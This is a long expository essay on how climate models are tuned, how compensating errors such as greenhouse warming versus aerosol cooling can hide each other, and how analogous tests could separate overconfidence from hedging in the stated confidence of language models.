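A global climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and calculates how air, water and heat move through it. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the typical width of a grid box as 25 to 300 km, which is far too coarse for individual clouds. Approximate submodels therefore represent clouds and other small-scale processes. They contain parameters, such as the speed at which ice crystals fall, whose values neither theory nor measurement can fix precisely. Tuning means choosing these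 values so that the model's output comes close to selected observations. Other fields call this calibration, but some climate modellers avoid the word because a parameter can also compensate for an unknown fault elsewhere in the model.

The main target is the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. The Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre (W/m²) and sends nearly all of it back to space. The difference, about 0.5 W/m², mostly warms the ocean. In a climate model, a change of 1 W/m² in this balance typically changes the global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 W/m², so modellers can shift the balance by 1 W/m² by changing the clouds' effect by 5%. Observations can't rule out a change that small, because the estimate of cloud cooling is uncertain by several W/m².

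For example, if ice crystals fall faster, fewer ice clouds remain, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. Several modelling groups adjust the fall speed to bring both flows close to the observed 240 W/m².

In 2014 Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 modelling centres, and 22 said they adjust parameters to get the properties they want. Seventy percent rated the energy balance as a decisive target. The centres adjusted clouds most often, and 65% frequently changed the submodel for how cloud droplets and ice crystals form and grow.

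Hourdin and colleagues warn that tuning to a few measures can improve those measures while making other parts of the model unphysical, so that it gets things "right for the wrong reasons". They call this overtuning. One symptom is that a real improvement to one submodel makes the whole model fit observations worse, because modellers had tuned the other parts to offset the old fault. Weather forecasters have known about this for decades, and Rahaman and Thiery saw the same effect when they corrected each image classifier before averaging. Hourdin and colleagues consider some compensation unavoidable and even desirable, since a model with the wrong energy balance simulates little else well, but they say the final parameter values should still be acceptable in studies of the individual processes.

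### Two explanations of the same warming

The best-known suspected compensation in climate models is between greenhouse gases and aerosols. Aerosols are tiny airborne particles, many from burning coal and oil, that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter and longer-lived. Nobody knows exactly how strong this cooling is or how strongly the climate responds to a change in its energy balance. A model can therefore match past warming with a strong response and strong aerosol cooling, or with a weak response and weak cooling.

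A simple formula, which Hourdin and colleagues give in slightly different notation, shows the trade-off:

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{F}{\kappa + a}$$

Here Δ*T* is the warming and *F* is the forcing, the change in the energy balance that greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences impose. For each degree of warming, the deep ocean takes up *κ* W/m² and the planet sends an extra *a* W/m² to space. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. A doubling adds a forcing of about 3.7 W/m², so the sensitivity is roughly 3.7/*a*, and a smaller *a* means a more sensitive climate. In an average model *κ* + *a* is about 2, and forcing was around 1.7 W/m² in 2003, which gives a warming of 1.7/2, or 0.85 °C.

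The table compares two invented models that both have *κ* = 0.7:

| | Low sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Climate sensitivity | 2.8 °C | 6.2 °C |
| Greenhouse forcing | +2.7 W/m² | +2.7 W/m² |
| Aerosol forcing | −1.0 W/m² | −1.6 W/m² |
| Total forcing | +1.7 W/m² | +1.1 W/m² |
| Past warming | 0.85 °C | 0.85 °C |

If greenhouse forcing doubles to 5.4 W/m² and cleaner air halves the aerosol cooling, the first model warms by 4.9/2.0, or about 2.5 °C, and the second by 4.6/1.3, or about 3.5 °C. Both models fit the past, but their projections differ by about 1 °C because the balance between greenhouse warming and aerosol cooling has changed.

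Real models show signs of this trade-off. *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) compared simulations of the 20th century and found that total human-caused forcing differed between models by a factor of two. More sensitive models tended to have smaller forcing. Much of the difference came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold.

Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, looked for the same pattern in the next generation of models. Models with higher sensitivity tended to have lower forcing, but the correlation was only about −0.5. Knutti thought this pattern was unlikely to be random. Modellers choose which submodels, forcing data and uncertain effects to include, and they know how much the Earth has warmed. For example, only seven of the 23 models included the effect of aerosols on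 cloud brightness, and only five included a second effect of aerosols on clouds.

The result was less clear in the next generation of models. Hourdin and colleagues call it "not so straightforward", and other modellers found fewer signs of deliberate compensation. Among models from around 2020, however, those whose clouds amplified warming most again tended to have the strongest cooling from aerosols' effects on clouds.

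A correlation across models doesn't show which of them have compensating errors, or that anyone intended the compensation. Knutti suggests that the same cloud parameters could affect both sensitivity and aerosol cooling, so changing one of them could produce offsetting effects even if nobody tuned the model to past warming. The correlation also matters less for long-range projections than for simulations of the past. In Knutti's simulations with a simpler climate model, a correlation of −0.5 narrowed the spread of simulated temperatures by about 20%. A correlation of −0.8 more than halved the spread in the 20th century but had little effect by 2100, when greenhouse gases dominated.

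### A model tuned openly to past warming

Most evidence about tuning to past warming is indirect, but one group has described doing it on purpose. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) explain in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* how the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology lowered its model's climate sensitivity.

The previous version had a sensitivity of 3.5 °C and already warmed more than the Earth had. The researchers then found and corrected several programming errors, and the sensitivity doubled to about 7 °C. In the corrected model, low clouds over the tropical oceans disappeared quickly as the climate warmed, which let in more sunlight. The old version's moderate sensitivity had apparently depended partly on these errors. The researchers did not want to restore them, and at that stage had no plans to add aerosol effects that could offset the extra warming,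 so they decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3 °C.

Measuring sensitivity in the full model takes weeks or months, so the group used a shortcut. They simulated ten years of the atmosphere alone with observed sea temperatures, repeated the run with the sea 4 °C warmer, and compared the energy balance. If the planet in the new version loses half as much extra heat per degree of warming as in the old one, the new version's sensitivity is about twice as high. Both runs could finish overnight, so the group could check the effect of each change the next morning.

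The most effective way to lower the model's climate sensitivity was to increase the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air. This put more moisture at the level where clouds form, so cloud cover shrank less with warming. Keeping more ice in cold clouds also lowered the sensitivity but made it harder to maintain Arctic sea ice. Another setting that lowered it left tropical land too dry. At one stage the sensitivity rose back to nearly 5 °C before the group settled on a version at about 2.8 °C.

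The finished model matches the observed warming very well, on average, across 100 simulations with one version and ten with another. This agreement is not independent evidence that the model is right, because the match was the goal. Mauritsen and Roeckner also say they did not constrain individual feedbacks, the ways clouds and other parts of the climate amplify or dampen warming. Some of these could therefore be wrong in opposite directions and still together produce 2.8 °C.

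Modellers disagree about whether this kind of tuning is legitimate. In the 2014 poll, 35% of centres rated 20th-century warming as a very important or decisive target, while 30% would not consider it at all during development. Some modellers want to keep the temperature record for testing the finished model, while others consider it too valuable to leave out of tuning. They also disagree about whether adjusting the sensitivity or the forcing is more acceptable. Tuning in general is hardly controversial, since 91% accepted adjusting a model to match the average global temperature or the energy balance. But these centres were attending a workshop on tuning, so they may have been more favourable to it than others.

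In *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model* (2015), Mauritsen and Roeckner argued that some tuning to past warming is practically unavoidable, and that modellers might as well do it explicitly. Their own institute's history supports this. While preparing the previous version of its model, the group left alone some parameters that they thought would change cloud feedbacks. They also saw no reason to add the effects of aerosols on clouds, because past warming already looked reasonable. The warming record therefore influenced the model even though the group had not adjusted any number to match it.

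Selection may have had a similar effect across the field. If development choices vary at random, a few models should have very high sensitivities. Mauritsen and Roeckner found fewer such models than expected in two generations of models. There may have been too few models to expect any, but groups may also have discarded the sensitive ones. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite their own 7 °C version as anecdotal support for the idea that groups discarded them.

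### One influence at a time

The most direct way to look for cancellation is to run a model with one influence switched on and the others held fixed. The two invented models would then give different answers:

| Influence | Low sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases only | +1.35 °C | +2.1 °C |
| Aerosols only | −0.5 °C | −1.2 °C |
| Both | +0.85 °C | +0.85 °C |

Geng, Xie and colleagues made this comparison for rainfall in *Magnitude uncertainty dominates intermodel spread in zonal-mean precipitation response*. They used simulations that varied only aerosols and covered 1965 to 1989, when global aerosol levels were rising. Aerosols pushed the tropical rain belts southward across the models, but the distance varied markedly. The size of the response accounted for 76% of the differences between models in how rainfall changed across latitudes. Simulations that included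 every influence would have mixed these differences with the models' responses to greenhouse gases.

These experiments show what each influence does in a model, but they don't show which model is right. The Earth has warmed under all the influences at once, so nobody has directly measured the warming from greenhouse gases alone. The separate effects also may not add up exactly to the combined effect, although they do in the invented models.

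Climate scientists partly get around the missing observation by comparing patterns. Greenhouse gases warm the whole planet, while industrial aerosols cool the Northern Hemisphere most, because most of the emissions are there. Researchers scale a model's pattern for each influence until the sum best matches the observed changes. If the low-sensitivity model were correct, this method would shrink the other model's greenhouse response to about 65% and its aerosol response to about 41%. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) therefore says that errors in the size of a forcing or response should not affect whether a study detects an influence, if the large-scale pattern is right. If the pattern is wrong, or if two influences have very similar patterns, the method can attribute the effect of one to the other.

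### Processes against satellites

A second approach is to check whether the parts of a model behave realistically, not just their combined result. The clearest example comes from CM3, a climate model from the US government's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory.

Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013), in *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, built two alternative versions of CM3 by changing uncertain cloud parameters. One was the size that cloud droplets must reach before they start to form rain. Raising this threshold strengthens the cooling from aerosols. Pollution gives clouds more but smaller droplets, which take longer to reach a higher threshold, so a polluted cloud lasts longer and reflects more sunlight.

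The researchers adjusted each version of the model to have the observed energy balance, and the versions' simulated climates for 1981–2000 were nearly indistinguishable. But the cooling from aerosols acting on clouds differed between versions by as much as 1.2 W/m², and the simulated histories differed too. Only one version came close to the observed 20th-century warming, which was 0.53 to 0.59 °C in the observations they used. *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model*, a conference abstract on the same work, concludes that the 20th-century warming in such models is "to a large degree, tunable".

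Suzuki, Golaz and Stephens (2013), in *Evaluating cloud tuning in a climate model with satellite observations*, then compared rain formation in the three versions with satellite measurements. The threshold that gave the best temperature trend gave the worst match to the satellites, and the reverse was also true. Here are the results, with the threshold radii that Suzuki and Jing (2017), in *Process-oriented evaluation of warm rain process in global models with satellite observations*, later reported:

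| Droplet radius at which rain starts | 20th-century warming | Match to temperature record | Match to satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 micrometres | 0.57 °C | Best | Worst |
| 8.2 micrometres (standard CM3) | 0.22 °C | Middle | Middle |
| 10.6 micrometres | About 0 °C | Worst | Best |

Suzuki and colleagues infer that the model contains compensating errors. If the rest of the model were right, the realistic threshold should also have produced realistic warming. It produced almost no warming, so at least one other part must be wrong, and the unrealistically low threshold offsets that error. This is strong evidence because the two tests use different observations. A developer who looked only at temperature would have chosen the version with the least realistic rain.

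The conflict appears in more than one model. Jing and Suzuki (2018), in *The Impact of Process-Based Warm Rain Constraints on the Aerosol Indirect Effect*, tested two formulas for rain formation in the Japanese model MIROC5.2. In satellite data, clouds whose droplets have radii below about 10 micrometres hardly ever produce rain, but in the model they rained readily with the standard formula. The alternative formula makes rain formation depend more strongly on the number of droplets. Doubling the number slows rain formation by about 71%, compared with about half in the standard formula. The alternative formula brought the clouds with the smallest droplets much closer to the observations.

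The researchers adjusted the new formula to keep a similar energy balance, then ran each version with pre-industrial and with present-day aerosol emissions while holding sea temperatures fixed. The difference between the two runs isolates the effect of the aerosols. The cooling effect of aerosols through clouds was 1.06 W/m² with the standard formula and 3.05 W/m² with the more realistic one. The IPCC's estimate of this effect at the time was 0.45 W/m², with a range of 0 to 1.2. A cooling effect of 3.05 W/m² would cancel about all of the estimated greenhouse forcing of 3.00 W/m², leaving no warming.

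Jing and Suzuki then looked for the cause. Rain washes aerosols out of the air, so if pollution suppresses rain, more pollution stays in the air and suppresses rain further. They switched off this feedback by using a fixed number of droplets when calculating how much aerosol the rain removed. With the more realistic formula, the cooling fell from 3.05 to 1.00 W/m². Most of the excess cooling therefore depended on the washing-out of aerosols, although this doesn't prove that the error lies there. They also suspect that the model lacks processes that make polluted clouds lose water, such as faster evaporation.

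A better submodel can sometimes remove the conflict. Michibata and Suzuki (2020), in *Reconciling Compensating Errors Between Precipitation Constraints and the Energy Budget*, report that a more sophisticated treatment of rain reconciles the satellite data with the energy budget. This suggests that modellers had to choose between a realistic process and a realistic total partly because earlier schemes simplified rain.

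Satellite measurements can also distinguish models whose overall cloud effect is the same. Kay, Hillman and colleagues compared two versions of a US model in *Exposing Global Cloud Biases in the Community Atmosphere Model*. Clouds had nearly identical effects on the energy balance in both versions, but were much more realistic in the newer one. The researchers used software that calculates what a satellite would have measured over the simulated clouds, which makes the comparison with real satellite measurements fairer.

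Even with such software, the comparison can go wrong. Muelmenstaedt, Nam and colleagues (2020) write in *Reducing the aerosol forcing uncertainty using observational constraints on warm rain processes* that using rain observations to narrow the estimates depends on understanding how rain intensity varies in both the models and the data, and on better ways of comparing them. Satellites also record clouds in today's climate, so a model could reproduce those clouds and still respond wrongly to more pollution or higher temperatures. When a realistic process makes the total worse, the satellite data show that another error exists but not where it is.

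### Many versions of one model

CM3 had only three versions, chosen by hand. Researchers can also vary many parameters together and keep every version that fits the observations. If those versions give similar results for the past but different projections for the future, past observations are not enough to show which projection is right.

Knutti did this with a simplified climate model fast enough to run many simulations. He varied climate sensitivity between 1 and 7 °C and scaled the aerosol forcing up or down. The standard set had an average sensitivity of 3.2 °C and an average forcing of 1.8 W/m², and it matched past warming well. When he made the aerosol cooling 0.5 W/m² stronger, the simulated warming no longer matched. To restore the match, he had to raise the average sensitivity to at least 5.2 °C, which made the long-term warming much larger.

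A short calculation shows why a small change in forcing requires a large change in sensitivity. Knutti used an estimated ocean heat uptake of 0.7 W/m² and an observed warming of 0.7 °C. With a total forcing of 1.8 W/m², the planet must be sending the other 1.1 W/m² back to space. That is 1.57 W/m² per degree of warming, which implies a sensitivity of 3.7/1.57, or about 2.4 °C. If the forcing is only 1.3 W/m², the planet sends back 0.6 W/m², and the sensitivity is about 4.3 °C. An error in the aerosol forcing well within the uncertainty therefore nearly doubles the estimated sensitivity.

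Full climate models are too slow to run thousands of times, so researchers can train an emulator, a statistical model that predicts the climate model's output from its parameters. Hourdin and colleagues describe one that needed only 16 runs of a full British model, plus many runs of a faster, coarser version. They also describe history matching, which rules out clearly unacceptable parameter values in stages. Because this method doesn't pick a single best set of values, researchers are less likely to settle on a model whose errors happen to cancel.

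All the versions still share the same equations. If the model leaves out a process that matters, changing the parameters cannot add it, and every version may be wrong in the same way, so agreement among them would not show that they are accurate. The results also depend on which parameters the researchers vary and how much disagreement with observations they accept. A set of versions can show that a model could fit the observations well despite large opposing errors, but researchers need another observation to tell which version has those errors.

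### Periods with a different balance of influences

Errors that cancel over a whole century may not cancel in every part of it. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse forcing kept rising. Suppose greenhouse forcing was 1.3 W/m² in 1975 and aerosol cooling had already reached its present strength. The low-sensitivity model would then have warmed by 0.15 °C and the high-sensitivity model would have cooled by 0.23 °C, even though the two agree by the end of the record.

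Mauritsen and Roeckner ran this test for the 7 °C sensitivity that they had tuned away. They used a simple model with two layers, one for the surface and one for the deep ocean, which closely reproduced the full model's temperatures:

| Sensitivity | Strongest aerosol forcing | Overall warming | 1960s to early 2000s | Energy imbalance in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2.8 °C | −0.65 W/m² | Close to observed | Close to observed | 0.76 W/m² |
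| 7 °C | −0.65 W/m² | About 0.5 °C too much | | |
| 7 °C | About −1.5 W/m² | Close to observed | Too cold | 0.80 W/m² |

Strong aerosol cooling could make the overall warming match observations, but not its timing. The researchers saw the same cold period in several of the newest full models with high sensitivity, so it isn't just a product of the two-layer model. The observed imbalance for 2005–2015 was 0.71 W/m², with an uncertainty of 0.10. Both versions with figures in the last column fall within that range, so this measurement, unlike the timing of the warming, could not have revealed the compensation.

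The test is not conclusive, because the geographical pattern of ocean warming could also hide a high sensitivity by temporarily holding back the global temperature. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that a stronger effect of this kind would reduce past warming but keep its timing realistic, without changing the long-term sensitivity. The test also relies on knowing how aerosol forcing changed over the decades. Natural variability adds more uncertainty, since it typically shifts a century's warming by about 0.1 °C in either direction.

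Researchers differ on whether the error lies in forcing or feedback. Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, concluded that feedbacks over the 20th century were probably too weak in the average of the models they examined. Knutti thought the most likely explanation for the good match to past warming was a small aerosol effect.

The contrast between models is larger in a much earlier climate. Hourdin and colleagues propose building models with unusually high and low sensitivities that both match 20th-century warming, then running them for the last ice age or the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago. Neither period had industrial aerosols to offset an error in sensitivity. Suppose ice sheets and lower greenhouse gas levels reduced the energy balance by 6 W/m² during the ice age. The ocean had thousands of years to adjust, so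 *κ* drops out of the formula. The low-sensitivity model would cool by 6/1.3, or 4.6 °C, and the high-sensitivity one by 6/0.6, or 10 °C.

That difference is far larger than the one in 1975, but the evidence is less direct. Researchers have to estimate ice-age temperatures from traces such as the chemistry of shells in ocean sediment, and estimate how the ice sheets changed the energy balance. Clouds and ice might respond differently in a cold world, so a model could fail the ice-age test and still be right about the coming century.

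### Publishing what was tuned

Agreement with observations tests a climate model only if the modellers didn't use those observations for tuning, and other researchers often cannot find out whether they did. The fifth phase of the main international comparison of climate models didn't require modelling groups to describe their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggest two reasons why groups don't describe it. Modellers may regard tuning as an unavoidable but "dirty" part of their work, more engineering than science. Some may also worry that describing it would help people who want to dismiss climate projections.

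They recommend that each group publish a description of its tuning along with its results. The description should cover individual submodels, components such as the atmosphere and ocean, and the complete system. It should explain how the group obtained the energy balance and whether the group used 20th-century warming in tuning. It should also list every parameter that the group had to push to its limit, since an extreme value can mean that the parameter is compensating for an error elsewhere. They also recommend publishing two or more versions of the same model that differ only in their tuning, as Golaz and colleagues did with CM3.

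Mauritsen and Roeckner's paper includes the target range, the order of the experiments and notes on the settings in each one. Readers can therefore see that the group aimed to match past warming, and which other properties it compromised to do so.

But a record of tuning doesn't measure the errors. A group can document every parameter and still not know that two of them offset each other. The record may also leave out choices that nobody thought of as tuning, such as keeping a submodel because the results looked good. An AI developer might similarly keep the version of a model with the best calibration score.

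### Whether tuning data can also confirm a model

In 2013, the philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argued that, in a Bayesian account of evidence, it is entirely proper to use the same data both to tune a model and as evidence for it. They were challenging the view, which many scientists would share, that modellers cannot use the temperature record as evidence for a model they have tuned to it.

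Suppose two rival designs each have one uncertain parameter with ten equally plausible settings. Design A reproduces past warming at five of its settings, and design B at only one. After tuning, both match the record perfectly. But before tuning, the chance of a match was 50% for A and 10% for B, so the match is five-to-one evidence for A. Modellers can therefore use the same record both to tune each design and to compare the two. Comparing only the tuned versions would wrongly suggest a tie.

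Mathias Frisch replied in 2015 by defending a weak form of predictivism, the view that a successful prediction can support a theory more than a fit to facts already taken into account. Frisch argued that climate model tuning is one case where it does.

The difference matters most when nobody knows how easily a model could have matched the data. In the example, the five-to-one result depends on knowing that A would have matched at five settings and B at one. With a full climate model, researchers can try only a small share of the possible settings, and they seldom record every submodel they rejected. They avoid much of this problem when the model correctly predicts something that played no part in those choices.

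In 2007, Schwartz and colleagues warned that climate models' agreement with past warming "may give a false sense of their predictive capabilities". Knutti quotes this warning and replies that the agreement is neither surprising nor a problem, as long as people stop treating it as an independent check. In his view, past warming narrows the range of acceptable models, just as observations narrow the range of parameters in simpler models. Models with different combinations of sensitivity and forcing remain, and running all of them forward gives a realistic range of projections. He adds that this works only if the models cover the real uncertainty, which the existing collection probably doesn't, because groups built the models for their own purposes and the models share some faults.

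The two invented models, with sensitivities of 2.8 and 6.2 °C, both give 0.85 °C of past warming, so neither side of the dispute can use that figure to choose between them, whether or not anyone used it for tuning. Only an observation for which the models give different values, such as the temperature in 1975, could favour one over the other.

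## Tests that separate the errors in AI systems

Researchers can detect two errors that cancel on every answer only under a condition where the system would report different confidence than an error-free system would. Five designs might create such a condition by changing the model, the prompt, the measure of confidence or the test. Researchers have tried parts of each design, mostly for other purposes.

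### Changing one cause at a time

Researchers could ask a base model and its post-trained version for their confidence under two prompts, one that allows hedging and one that suppresses it. These are invented signed gaps, in percentage points, for a case in which each cause alone gives a gap of 12 points:

| | Hedging suppressed | Hedging allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | −12 |
| Post-trained model | +12 | 0 |

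An ordinary calibration test measures only the bottom right cell, where the error is zero. The other three cells show that this zero is the sum of two errors, +12 and −12. Separate rows for the model after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning would also show which stage causes the overconfidence.

The interaction measures whether hedging has the same effect in both models:

$$\text{interaction}=(g_{\text{post, allowed}}-g_{\text{post, suppressed}})-(g_{\text{base, allowed}}-g_{\text{base, suppressed}})$$

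Here it is (0 − 12) − (−12 − 0) = 0, so the two causes simply add up. Other explanations also give the released model a gap of zero, but they predict different values elsewhere:

| Explanation | Base, suppressed | Base, allowed | Post-trained, suppressed | Post-trained, allowed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate causes | 0 | −12 | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-training causes both errors | 0 | 0 | +12 | 0 | −12 |
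| The prompt against hedging raises confidence in any model | +12 | 0 | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| No errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If post-training causes both errors, they still cancel in the released model, so an interaction is not evidence against cancellation. The third pattern is harder to interpret because the prompt may create overconfidence, or the base model may already have had both errors. Questions with a known probability could help distinguish these explanations. For example, the chance that a die will not land on six is 83%, so if the prompt makes a model output 95%, it is adding overconfidence.

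Measuring confidence in percentage points can also create an interaction between errors that act independently. In the earlier example, overconfidence squares the odds and hedging takes their square root. At a true chance of 95%, overconfidence alone gives a gap of +4.7 points, hedging alone gives −13.7, and both together give 0. The interaction is +9.0 points because confidence has little room to rise above 95%. The same limit may explain part of the +17.7-point interaction in the experiment that showed or hid Gemma 3 12B's first answer.

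Huang and colleagues carried out half of this design. They followed Tülu 3 through each stage of post-training but did not vary hedging. They also measured the entropy of the first answer token, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options. Entropy fell from 3.6 in the base model to 2.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.2 after DPO and 1.9 after reinforcement learning.

In a separate test, researchers told the instruct version of LLaMA-3-8B to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. High-confidence wrong answers fell only from 324 to 306, and the model kept just 65.2% of its right answers. A prompt against hedging could also change the answers, and therefore the accuracy. Researchers can avoid this by collecting each model's answers once, then asking for its confidence in those answers under both prompts. Accuracy is then equal in both columns, so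 it cancels out of the interaction.

A prompt against hedging may also be too weak, so if it has no effect, either the model doesn't hedge or the prompt failed to stop it. When Yeh and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for hedged answers, its calibration error on one set of questions rose from 23.9 to 25.1 points, while their own correction roughly halved the error.

Base models often can't state their confidence in a usable form. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, planned to compare the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They offered five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", but the base model used almost only the two extremes. A rule they had set in advance excluded its ratings, so they could not make the comparison. Researchers could instead read the probabilities the model assigns to "yes"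 and "no", but they would miss any hedging that appears only in stated confidence. They could also start from the model after supervised fine-tuning, but they would miss whatever that stage had changed.

### Comparing stated confidence with another reading

If hedging lowers a model's confidence just before the model states it, measuring confidence elsewhere in the model might reveal the higher value. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

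Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts would turn out right. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developers had trained to forecast events. Its stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. When it stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. The researchers also tested two GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI without changing the models themselves. The probes had a lower expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points, in every forecasting test:

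| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, main test | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, sports news | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera news | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28.7 | 5.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 25.5 | 10.2 |

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, while the stated confidence was not adjusted using such data. On the main test, the probe and the stated confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the probe was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. Rescaling the stated confidence might have removed much of the difference in calibration. On competition maths, the researchers did rescale the stated confidence of a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, which gave an ECE of 12.5 points, compared with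 14.3 for the probe.

A more basic problem with this method is that a probe trained on correctness would match the system's stated confidence whether the system had two cancelling errors or none. In the odds example, overconfidence raises 80% to 94% and hedging brings it back to 80%. The probe would also give 80%, because that is how often such answers are right. Researchers need a reading that includes the overconfidence but not the hedging. Evidence of cancelling errors would be a reading of 94% when the system states 80%, together with a stated confidence that rises toward 94% when researchers suppress the hedging.

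Token probabilities might help separate hedging from overconfidence, since they come from the answer itself and not from a separate statement about it. Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would later stand behind its answer, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance. Hedging could be part of this remainder. But Kumaran measured how well the remainder ranked answers, not whether it raised or lowered average confidence, so the result doesn't show that hedging offsets overconfidence.

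Probes can also fail on unfamiliar tasks. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on four sets of factual questions. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's ECE was between 1.4 and 7.8 points, compared with 17.8 to 66.1 for stated confidence. On maths problems, the probe still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were right. The probe mainly identified which questions the model could answer, and its AUROC was only 0.65 when separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

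Some of what a probe detects may be visible in the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. In nine of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe at the earliest layer that worked did not beat a classifier given only the words of the prompt. Any claim that a probe has found a model's hidden confidence needs a comparison with this kind of classifier.

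Comparing two measures of confidence can also produce false signs of hedging. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated both stated confidence and the agreement between repeated answers, then compared them using 50% as the cutoff between low and high. They found 90 cases of low stated confidence with high agreement, and only nine of high stated confidence with low agreement. But the calibrated stated confidence hardly ever exceeded 50%, so there were few chances to find the second kind. On average, the two measures differed by only 0.6 points.

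A model's written reasoning may not show why its forecast changed, so searching it for signs of caution, like the o3 trace that lowered a forecast "to hedge", is a simpler test but may miss some hedging. Sarfati and colleagues tested how well the reasoning tracks the forecast by removing one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases this moved the forecast probability by more than five points, but in 107 of them the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. They also found that a larger version of the forecaster stated almost the same confidence when made to answer without reasoning, so if that model hedges, the hedging probably doesn't start in the written reasoning.

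### Varying difficulty and caution in steps

Researchers could add cues for caution to a question without changing the answer, such as a remark that a mistake would be costly. If they keep the model's answers fixed and strengthen the cue in steps, only confidence can change. An invented example:

| Cue for caution | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 92% | +12 points |
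| Mild | 80% | 86% | +6 points |
| Moderate | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Strong | 80% | 74% | −6 points |

The model would look perfectly calibrated on a benchmark whose questions happen to contain moderate cues. The +12 at the top of the table is the important result because it shows the overconfidence that the cues offset. A model that starts at zero and becomes underconfident as the cues get stronger is also hedging, but it has no overconfidence to cancel.

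Varying only the difficulty is less informative, because flat confidence can also make the gap between confidence and accuracy change sign, as in LifeEval. Researchers could instead vary both difficulty and cues. If each stronger cue lowers confidence at every level of difficulty while accuracy stays the same, flat confidence alone can't explain the result.

The closest experiment varied confidence and caution separately. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to decline. They modelled the chance of declining as

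$$\Pr(\text{decline})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_C\,\text{conf})}}$$

with a further term for the question's difficulty. The model declines half the time when its confidence is −*β*<sub>0</sub>/*β<sub>C</sub>*, which serves as its threshold. With invented values of *β*<sub>0</sub> = 3 and *β<sub>C</sub>* = −6, the threshold is 50%, and a model with 70% confidence declines 23% of the time. If a cautious prompt raises *β*<sub>0</sub> to 4.2, the threshold rises to 70%, and the same model declines half the time although its confidence hasn't changed.

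The researchers then changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B by adding a pattern of activity to its layers, at four strengths in each direction. The model declined to answer less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it. In another phase, they told the models what threshold to use and varied it. The two methods give researchers one way to change confidence and another to change caution.

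Confidence and caution are not fully separate in this test. The researchers built the pattern from the difference between confidence in the best answer and confidence in declining, so adding it may also have changed the model's caution directly. They also measured whether the model declined, which a calibration score ignores if it leaves out unanswered questions. To show whether two errors cancel, the same methods would need to use stated probabilities and measure the signed gap at each step.

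### Comparing versions that score equally

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models may still behave differently outside that domain. Researchers could train several versions of a model, keep those with equally good calibration on a benchmark, and compare them on other questions. The versions need to differ only in their random seed, which sets random choices such as the order of the training data.

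If the versions diverge, the benchmark score did not determine how they behave elsewhere. To find out whether errors had cancelled, researchers would also have to suppress hedging in each version. Three invented versions, with gaps in percentage points, show what they might find:

| Version | Overconfidence | Hedging | Benchmark gap | Gap if hedging halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −4 | 0 | +2 |
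| B | +8 | −8 | 0 | +4 |
| C | +12 | −12 | 0 | +6 |

More sensitive climate models can also have stronger aerosol cooling, which offsets some of their extra warming. A similar pattern in AI systems, where the more overconfident ones also hedge more, can be a false result of measurement noise. If researchers measure overconfidence with hedging suppressed, then subtract it from the total gap between confidence and accuracy to estimate hedging, any error in the first figure appears in the second with the opposite sign. They can avoid this by measuring the two on separate sets of questions.

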